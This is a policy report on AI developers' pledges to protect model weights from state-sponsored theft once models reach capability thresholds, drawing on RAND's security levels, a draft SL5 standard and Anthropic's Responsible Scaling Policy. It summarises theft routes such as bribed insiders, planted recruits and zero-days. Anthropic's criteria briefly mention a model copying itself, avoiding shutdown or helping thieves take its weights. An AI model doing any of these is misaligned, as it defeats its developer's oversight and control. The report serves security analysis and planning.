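# Pledges to protect AI model weights from state attackers once models reach higher capability levels

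## Model weights, state attackers and promises tied to future capabilities

Companies store each of their most capable AI models as a set of files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Governments with large hacking and intelligence services have obvious reasons to try. Several developers have promised stronger defences against such services, but only once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Such a promise is called a deferred pledge in this report. It normally appears in a safety framework, a published policy that links what a developer's models can do to the safeguards the developer will apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks.

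The value of a deferred pledge depends on which attackers the developer has in mind, how long the defences take to build, and what the developer will do if the model is ready before the defences are.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer chooses the model's structure (its architecture), feeds it enormous amounts of data, and adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and for the largest models they take up terabytes.

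Training a model costs far more than running it, and someone who steals the weights pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Having such a model process about 750 words costs an estimated half a cent or less. The thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights.

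A thief who runs the model on their own hardware also escapes the developer's supervision. When customers use a model over the internet, every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests and answers), keep logs for its staff to review, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

Stolen weights retain one safeguard, the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, because its effects are part of the weights. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that further training could almost certainly remove this safeguard for less than 1% of the original training cost. For GPT-4, that would be under $780,000, based on its reported training cost. A thief could then give the altered model to others, and *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, lists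 the large-scale spread of such unconstrained copies among the dangers of theft.

Anthropic's policy therefore separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one. This matters because a model can be worth stealing even if it has no customers. Its weights are exposed to theft from the moment they exist, including during training and the months of testing before release.

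*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run and retrain the model without doing any research. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a government that is behind in AI could gain years of technological advantage from such a theft. Anthropic's 2023 policy anticipated models whose weights would greatly speed up a hostile AI program. Stealing those weights would be valuable even to a state that did not want to use the model against anyone.

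Stolen weights lose value as developers release better models, though, unless the thief can improve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a weight file is only one model, while a training method keeps its value over several generations of models.

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report does record other break-ins at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The absence of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks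 they knew of had never become public.

### Five classes of attacker

A promise to stop "hackers" means little unless it specifies which ones. RAND's 2024 study, which included interviews with 32 experts, sorted attacks into five classes of Operational Capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. It also defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used both scales in their own study.

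| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart such attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
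| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access | SL3: can likely thwart such attackers |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
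| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation, and each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. RAND put insiders in OC3 with the criminal gangs because it judged that a sound defence against either costs about the same. An insider here is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who steals for someone else or under pressure.

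The table classifies operations, which talk of "state-level" security overlooks, since the same intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. OC4 covers its ordinary work. RAND estimated that the top nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. That estimate is at least of the right order, since the press reports RAND cites credit American agencies with 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers operations against the few targets a government wants most. These may have ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and may run for years. A billion dollars for one operation is a lot even for a large state, given that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020.

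A developer that had reached SL4 could fairly say that it was secure against states, if it meant their ordinary operations. That claim would be false, or at least unsupported, if one of those states made the developer's weights a top priority. The states most likely to do so are those that believe the model matters. When a model becomes capable enough for its developer to strengthen security, foreign services also have more reason to spend money on stealing it, so a pledge aimed at OC4 may take effect just as the likely attacker becomes OC5.

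The line between state and non-state attackers is also blurry. In 2023 Anthropic promised strong protection against "non-state attackers", but excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. It makes more sense to group them with governments, as the term "state program" does. It covers a government's own hacking or intelligence operation, or a group with government backing and resources.

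RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher levels, and for SL5 it says only that someone "could plausibly" claim such protection. This caution reflects serious disagreement among the experts. Some thought that the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND defined each level by its result and then estimated the minimum measures needed to achieve it, warning that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that announces "SL4" may therefore mean that a state's standard operation would probably fail, as RAND intended, or only that it has worked through the list.

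RAND's scale assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND noted that a developer has a much harder task if its own country's services use state power at home. The scale's staffing figures also date from 2024. In an essay in the *Launch Sequence* collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), members of the RAND team warn that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If ten people with a good model can do what once took a hundred, SL3 stops fewer criminal gangs than its definition suggests.

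### The four parts of a deferred pledge

RAND's scale measures security, but RAND explicitly left open which level a given model needs. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are an attempt to answer this question. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines them as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which further safety measures become necessary. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, but it is easier to measure.

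Take an invented developer, Fernhill, which publishes the following promise:

> If our tests show that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, we will protect its weights well enough that a standard operation by a leading intelligence service would probably fail. We will hold the weights on an isolated network and allow no more than thirty vetted staff to work with them. If a model passes the test before the network is ready, we will pause its training until the network is ready.

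(An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no ordinary connection to the internet or to the company's other systems.) Fernhill's promise has a trigger, an attacker to stop, a list of measures, and a rule for what happens if the trigger comes before the measures are in place. Most problems with real pledges come from one of these parts being vague or missing.

The trigger determines when the promise becomes binding. Fernhill has tied its trigger to a test, so an outsider who saw the results could tell whether a model had passed. If Fernhill had written "when we judge that a model poses a severe risk", the company itself would decide when it was bound. However, a poor test can miss an ability that the model has.

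The attacker named in Fernhill's pledge determines how much security Fernhill must provide. The pledge's wording corresponds to OC4, and therefore to SL4. If the wording were "state actors" instead, nobody could tell whether Fernhill had to build SL4 or SL5, which require very different work.

When a pledge names specific security measures, outsiders can see whether the work has begun. Some developers have instead promised a result and left the means for later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of Magic, a company that builds coding models. Magic gave two examples of safeguards for deployed models and promised that "a full set of mitigations will be detailed publicly" by the time it had finished implementing its policy. Those safeguards concern misuse by customers, but a pledge on weight security could be worded the same way. Until the details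 were published, outsiders could not tell whether the company was on schedule or had not started.

A pledge can also include a rule for what the developer must do if its security is not ready in time. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a strict one, under which the company would pause training whenever a model's abilities were about to outpace the security in place. Without such a rule, a developer that misses its deadline has broken its promise, but nothing further happens. The rule is also the only part of the pledge that requires the developer to give anything up before the defences exist, and it faces the most commercial pressure.

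### Why wait?

The plainest reason to defer this protection is that it makes work slower and less convenient. SL4 restricts who can touch a model, on which machines and through which interfaces, and RAND expected it to demand significantly more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below. In 2023 Anthropic did not believe that merely possessing the models of the day posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Guarding such a model against an intelligence service would slow every researcher who worked with it and prevent little harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same trade-off when they asked experts about protecting research know-how. The experts generally did not dispute the need for strong security or the heavy burden it imposes, but they disagreed about whether what an organization had to protect was worth the disruption. Setting a capability threshold is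 one way for a developer to decide in advance when it is.

Developers also argue that nobody can specify safeguards for systems that do not exist. Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow, but noted that people have already studied the pathogens in the highest biosafety level, while the most dangerous AI models do not yet exist. It thought any detailed plan for those models would almost certainly become outdated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise calls it difficult to anticipate which mitigations will suit capabilities far beyond the current frontier.

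This second argument is a good one for many safeguards but a rather poor one for weight security. Preventing customers from misusing a future model depends heavily on what that model can do, whereas preventing an intelligence service from copying its weights depends mostly on the capabilities of intelligence services that already exist. In 2024, RAND set out provisional measures for SL4 and SL5 without knowing what the models of 2026 would be like. Some uncertainty remains because a very capable model might itself help a thief, a possibility that Anthropic raised in 2023. Any plan can be expected to need revision for that reason, but the uncertainty hardly justifies having no plan.

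The basic objection to deferring security measures is that they can take years to put in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some improvements to come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top level of its scale, was not possible at the time. A deferred pledge works only if the warning before its trigger is longer than the lead time, which is the time from starting work on a security level to having it in operation.

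Anthropic's 2023 policy allows a rough estimate of how much warning a developer would have before a model reached the level of concern. The company aimed to design its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below that level, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put recent growth at about fivefold a year in training compute and threefold a year in the efficiency of algorithms, or fifteenfold combined. At that pace a sixfold margin lasts about eight months, which is not enough time to rebuild a data centre. Anthropic meant the margin to cover the time that testing takes, and it also planned to forecast each model's abilities before training, so a careful developer would have had more than eight months' notice.

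The other half of the objection is that theft is permanent, because a developer cannot recall a copied file. A stolen model can also become more capable, since new training methods can improve an old model at low cost and a state that holds the weights can apply each one as it appears. This weakens a fair reply from defenders of waiting, which is that a model below the threshold is, by the developer's own measure, not very dangerous, so its theft is a tolerable commercial loss. In 2023 Anthropic partly allowed for such improvement by counting what a model could do after modest further training, though only with the techniques known at the time.

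Early intruders are a further problem, which the reply does not address. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, a class of intruder that includes state hackers, stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. An intelligence service that enters a developer's systems while the models are harmless may still be there when they reach the threshold, in which case the developer would be building its new defences around an intruder already inside.

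These points are stronger objections to starting late than to using thresholds. A developer could delay the daily restrictions that slow its researchers but start immediately on buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend roughly this to any organization that thinks it may need the upper levels. The drawback is that the developer may spend money on defences that turn out to be unnecessary, or necessary later than expected.

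A developer that has not strengthened its security in advance has to rely on its rule for what to do when security falls behind. Pausing training keeps a model from becoming more capable, but it does not make the existing weights any safer, because they are still protected only by the company's current defences. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this case separately. If a model had already passed the next capability level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete them.

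## What it takes to keep weights from a state program

Whether a developer would have to pause, and for how long, depends on which security measures it has promised to build. The usual reference for these measures is RAND's 2024 study, whose lists rest on expert judgement.

### Where the lists come from

RAND compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights with help from experts it interviewed. They were 14 senior people at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The methods range from ordinary ones, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software, to ones out of reach for most thieves, such as taking over the building by military force or using a steady supply of "zero-days" (flaws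 the software's maker does not yet know about). RAND included a method if there was a documented real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation using that method has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Success only means getting closer to the weights, and the hypothetical target is an average technology company with basic security. Bribing or persuading an employee scores 4 for OC3 and OC4 attackers and 5 for OC5. Training an agent and placing them among the company's job candidates scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

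These scores helped determine which defence belongs to which level. If a method scores above 1 for OC4 but not for OC3, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods, including the planted job candidate, are probably infeasible for everyone below OC4, so even a company that has prepared thoroughly for criminals may not have considered them. RAND later revised the lists of defences in further rounds of consultation, partly to add backups.

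The scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most to a state-level pledge. The experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about zero-days at scale and about side channels, which are signals such as radio emissions or power use that reveal what a computer is processing. RAND thought its assessments could well be too low, since some states have used new methods for years before anyone else discovered them.

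### What each level demands

The table gives the main measures for the three upper levels. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | A few centrally managed stores | Machines physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot release the weights |
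| Data going out | One option for researchers: under 1% of the weights' size a year | Hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Buildings | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in | No phones or other digital devices near the machines | Armed guards; frequent inspection of every device |
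| Hardware | Reputable suppliers | Audited code in all hardware | Built in-house, or from suppliers that the national security community recommends |
| Staff | Background checks; new screening every six months for people with access | Vetting on the model of the US program for nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody works with the system alone; bodyguards for senior officials |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | A dedicated team searching for unknown flaws |
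| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent only if it should hold when all the others have failed. The number of independent layers required doubles at each step because richer attackers have more zero-days.

In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and expected that completing its list of SL5 measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community". It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several measures on the list did not exist yet. However, RAND left out any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so reaching SL5 mostly required a lot of engineering, some of which RAND warned might take years.

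RAND did not judge SL4 to be out of reach. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage requirements, though a more specialised service might, and it said that data centres might have to change. It also wanted the security team to have a veto over product decisions and a noticeable share of the budget. In 2024, keeping a pledge to stop a state's ordinary operations would therefore have been expensive but conceivable, but nobody could have kept a pledge to stop its top-priority operations.

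The most detailed later attempt to specify SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading AI developers, government specialists and staff from data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, was published in March 2026 and covers only the measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, mostly buildings, hardware and staffing. Its acknowledgements include security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that either company endorses it.

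### Isolated networks and trusted chips

Isolating a network removes a distant hacker's easiest route, but theft is still possible. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. According to press reports cited by RAND, it got in with the help of a mole and hacked suppliers.

In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, all work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connections. Only machines in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network can handle the weights directly. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. To move the weights between buildings, someone has to carry them on encrypted storage.

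The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so researchers studying a model there could no longer write a few lines of code, look at the result and try something else within a minute. Interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of a model and often serves safety, needs direct access to the weights, so it would fall under these restrictions. RAND had already noted that popular interpretability and debugging software breaks its rules for SL3 because it gives the user the full weights. To limit the disruption, the draft lets researchers experiment more freely on the wider network, away from the weights.

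Isolating the weights is commercially difficult because customers reach a model over the internet. Encrypting stored weights only partly protects them, because a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, keeps the key there, runs only approved code and releases only the model's answer. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly considered this an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use on AI chips.

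Confidential computing still has serious gaps. In 2024 RAND observed that on AI chips it did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Almost two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that manufacturers still did not design their products to resist physical attacks. They also noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection, so the AI chip is vulnerable if that processor is compromised. An attacker may also be able to combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. Developers cannot fix most of these problems themselves. Chipmakers take years to add security features, and developers have to request them while the chip is still being designed.

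For SL5, RAND wanted to go further and keep the weights of every model in service inside a sealed device that could run the model but not output its weights. Banks and internet authorities already protect small cryptographic keys with such devices, called hardware security modules. A version for model weights would have to hold terabytes and work alongside many others at high speed, and RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

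### Buildings, suppliers and staff

For physical protection at SL5, the draft standard borrows the US government's construction rules for rooms where its agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure with radio shielding, and windows are banned unless safety codes require them. A pair of interlocking doors lets in one authorised person at a time. Inside, there are no wireless devices, and at least two cleared people must be present. None of this is scientifically difficult, but a developer cannot easily add it to a data centre already full of running machines.

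Suppliers are a harder problem, because a developer can guard a building perfectly and still install a sabotaged component. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other defence. They want developers to inspect critical components, for example by X-ray, and to keep checking their suppliers. RAND's SL4 list requires audits of the code in all hardware, and RAND named AI chips and network cards as particularly large gaps. RAND also doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict security review, because the software depends on so many other packages. The developer would have to secure all of them or write its own replacement.

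Spies can get help from employees who have no wish to betray their employer. RAND explains that an intelligence service can hide its identity and invent a cause that suits the target. An engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast might help what looks like a campaign to slow it down. An employee can also take money to try out a "demo product" without realising that it is a bribe. Screening for disloyalty would miss such people, which is why the upper levels rely heavily on limiting what any one person can do.

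The simplest measure is to limit how many people can access the weights. Under RAND's SL3 list, 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. Interfaces that let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model would ease the dispute, because developers would not have to trust those researchers as much.

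### Caps on outgoing data

If other defenses fail, a developer can still slow the theft. Model weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a cable or device that physically limits how much data can pass can still carry the model's answers, but copying the weights through it would take a long time.

The main advantage of a cap on outgoing bandwidth is that it slows theft even if nobody notices the thief. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief using the whole connection would need about 9 days to copy it at 10 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

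Compression shortens these times. A model usually still works reasonably well with only 4 bits per parameter, which halves the size of a copy. Some models also consist of many partly separate "experts", and a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a fraction of them. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table shows the effect on the example. Its last column applies RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, or roughly 12.7 kilobits a second for this model.

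| What the thief needs | 10 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second | 5% of the full file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 terabyte | 9 days | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy, 500 gigabytes | 5 days | 46 days | 10 years |
| Tenfold reduction, 100 gigabytes | 22 hours | 9 days | 2 years |

Twenty years is effectively permanent protection for a technology that changes this quickly. Two years is less reassuring, because state hackers can go unnoticed for a long time. RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month seems surprisingly generous, because an attacker could use it to send out a 4-bit copy of this model in ten months. But several people must also approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the SL4 limit still applies to network connections.

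A developer could respond by lowering the cap, and could bring it close to zero for storage or a closed research environment. But a system that serves customers has to send them answers. An English word takes about six bytes, so the 5% limit lets through around 260 words a second. If each customer receives ten words a second, the connection can serve 26 people at once. Ordinary text compression might raise that to about a hundred, which is still far too few for a product with millions of users. A developer can add machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but then a thief who breaks into several can take a different piece of the weights from each.

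Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the legitimate traffic instead, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, and that developers will otherwise need different controls. Caps also interfere with training, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, whose machines must constantly exchange updates. The draft's limits might make such training infeasible or require staff to carry the updates between buildings every day.

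This explains the heated debate RAND recorded about caps on outgoing data. Some experts considered them an extremely useful safeguard with little effect on normal work, and others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both camps can be right, because a strict cap is workable for a research cluster that produces short results but not for a popular chatbot. At least one developer already limits outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists such limits among the company's defences against non-state thieves. No cap prevents distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's answers.

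### The timing condition

Suppose a developer starts building the promised security at the first reliable sign that a model will reach the threshold. It can keep its pledge without a halt only if the security takes no longer to build than the model takes, from then, to reach the threshold. Otherwise, it can halt for the difference between the two times, continue without the promised protection, or change the pledge.

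Few values for L are available. RAND said only that some parts of SL5 would take "years" and gave no figure for SL4. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which they say requires starting now. Counted from the end of March 2026, their target implies a lead time of 21 to 45 months, depending on whether SL5 is ready at the beginning of 2028 or the end of 2029. They also want developers who have completed the slow preparations to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

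One possible value for W is the eight months of warning that Anthropic's 2023 testing margin would give at recent rates of progress. Another is based on OpenAI's expectation, cited in the draft standard, that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The standard is mainly for developers close to fully automating AI research. If "by 2028" means the start of that year, a developer that began in March 2026 would have 21 months.

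| Situation | Warning (W) | Lead time (L) | Halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer starts when its tests give warning | 8 months | 21 to 45 months | 13 to 37 months |
| Developer starts in March 2026, threshold arrives at the beginning of 2028 | 21 months | 21 to 45 months | None to 24 months |
| Developer has finished all slow preparations before the warning | 8 months | 6 months | None |

The lead times in the first two rows are a project's targets, and a first attempt at something this complicated could easily take longer. The warning time is also uncertain, because a model may improve faster than expected or a test may miss what it can do. Even so, the difference between the first row and the last is too large to be explained by imprecise estimates. A developer that waits for its test results before starting on SL5 has in effect promised to stop for one to three years while its competitors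 continue. Few companies seem likely to do this, even if they had pledged to.

A developer can make the promise believable by starting work before the warning, because those early months count towards L. With a lead time of 45 months and a warning of 8 months, it has to begin at least 37 months before the first alarming test result. Fernhill, the invented developer that promised an isolated network, never said when it would begin building one. It could truthfully announce for years that no model had passed its test, do no work on the network in that time, and then be unable to keep its pledge without a long halt.

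A developer can shorten the lead time (L) somewhat by working on several security levels at once. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but makes an exception for organizations that have to move up several levels within a few years. The slowest part then determines L, and for SL5 that is likely to be the chips or the buildings.

### Could a company do it alone?

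Thiergart and colleagues believe the industry can reach SL5 if it starts early, and they see room to adapt existing methods to the way AI companies work. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, also treats SL5 as a realistic goal, but not for companies on their own. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that SL5 is far beyond what private firms can provide and that only a government has the necessary powers. Its examples of what a government could provide are isolated facilities at secure locations, help against foreign infiltration, and physical separation.

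Part of this argument is too strong, because a company can buy land, shield a room, hire guards and disconnect a network itself. Money and time limit this work far more than legal authority does. The draft standard lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and RAND did not consider government accreditation necessary even at SL5.

The argument is much stronger when applied to staff. A company can interview an applicant and call their references, but it cannot use a government's clearance system, and it has no intelligence service to warn it that a foreign agency is trying to recruit one of its engineers. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own scheme, with five levels of vetting and monitoring, as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is good enough. They also mention resources that government contractors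 can get but other private companies normally cannot, such as encryption devices that the US National Security Agency certifies for government use and access to a government program for trusted chip manufacturing. A developer might therefore need an agreement with its government more than it needs the government to take over.

*AI Security Priorities* doubts that the market gives companies enough reason to build all of this, even if they could. Each additional layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The protections also slow a company's research. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much, and the measures with the greatest effect on productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

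The draft SL5 standard gives some support to the view that SL5 would end competitive research, since it says that the requirements might rule out training one model across several sites. It also tries to keep ordinary work moving, for instance by letting the protected model plan an experiment inside the enclave and having weaker models carry it out elsewhere. Nobody knows yet whether that is fast enough. Commercially, a developer's speed matters relative to its rivals, so SL5 would harm a company far less if every other developer had to meet it too. A company cannot impose SL5 on its rivals, and a single government can impose it only on developers within its reach. Covering the rest would require governments to negotiate with one another, which *AI Security Priorities* lists among the things that companies cannot do for themselves.

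## Anthropic's promise of an ASL-4 security standard, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, while RAND was still preparing its study, Anthropic outlined a security standard against state attackers, which it called ASL-4. The outline took up part of a page in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 fully one level before any of its models would need it. Over the next eighteen months, it decided which models would need ASL-4, stopped describing what the standard would contain, and withdrew its promise to define levels in advance.

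### The levels and the promise

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic put chess programs at ASL-1 and its Claude 2 model at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each level from ASL-2 up had one set of measures for storing the weights and another for letting people use the model. At ASL-3, criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and a state should have to spend a significant amount to do so.

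Anthropic left the row for ASL-4 almost blank because it expected any early definition to go out of date. Instead, it made what it called an iterative commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on. This commitment let Anthropic postpone the security work but set a deadline for deciding what that work should be, whereas most deferred pledges let a developer postpone both.

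Anthropic's statements differ on what it had to define by then. Near the start of the policy, Anthropic promised to define "ASL-4", and a footnote explained that such a label refers mainly to a set of safety measures. On that reading, the promise covered the security standard. In its detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised only a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and tests that would give warning of them. When it announced the policy, however, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-4 "measures" did not exist yet and that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". The difference had no practical consequences in 2023 but became important in 2025.

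### What Anthropic thought ASL-4 would take

Anthropic guessed that a model would need ASL-4 if it had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, if it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or if its weights would massively boost a malicious AI program.

Anthropic wanted such a model to have better security than the strongest technology companies had at the time. Theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thief. Many of the measures it gave as examples reappear in the draft SL5 standard of 2026 or in RAND's lists, including rooms that meet the intelligence agencies' physical standards, software protection fit for top-secret material, and confidential computing.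 Anthropic also wanted hired attackers to test the defences starting from privileged internal accounts. Automated monitoring would look for attempts to copy out the weights, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Outside auditors would help verify these measures.

Anthropic's sketch is probably closer to SL5 than to SL4 on RAND's scale. A $20 million theft would cost twice RAND's ceiling for a state's ordinary operation, but it would not be prohibitively expensive for a government that badly wants the model. However, "state-level actors" could also mean states running only their ordinary operations, and Anthropic did not say which it meant.

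Anthropic expected the work to need new security research and "multiple years of advance planning", and it offered its guess so that preparations could begin as early as possible. The deadline it set fits poorly with this, because the iterative commitment required Anthropic to define ASL-4 only when it reached ASL-3, which it thought might become relevant within a year or two. If the company waited for the definition before it started building, it would be ready in time only if its models then took several years to go from ASL-3 to ASL-4. Anthropic did not estimate how long that would take.

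### Pausing, locking down and deleting

Anthropic intended its response procedure to apply to every level, including those it had not yet defined. It would test a model for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would activate that security and continue training. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training while it analysed how dangerous the model was.

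What came next depended on the analysis:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would design new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.
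- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to stop training a model close to ASL-4 if it had not yet written the ASL-4 standard. It therefore had a commercial reason to write the standard early, which developers lack under most deferred pledges.

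Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause, or a long delay between training and release. Its partners would keep access to existing models, which would presumably bring in some revenue. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy.

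The policy allowed Anthropic to depart from its commitments in two ways. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. It could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes. Amendments were not limited to emergencies, although Anthropic expected most to be small.

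### October 2024: a new meaning for ASL

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards only. Anthropic had previously also used the term for the models that needed those safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds now determined which safeguards a model required, so a model could need ASL-3 security without needing the ASL-3 deployment rules.

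Anthropic set two thresholds. A model would cross the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and need ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. A model would cross the one for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It would then need at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require protection against theft by states as well, especially if the model dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic kept only this expectation from its 2023 sketch, dropping the mentions of secure rooms, privileged test attacks and years of planning.

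Anthropic weakened its promise to define ASL-4. It wrote that it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would test any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. In 2023, the deadline had been before further training. The change matters for security because a model can be stolen before it is released. The changelog lists eleven notable changes but omits this one.

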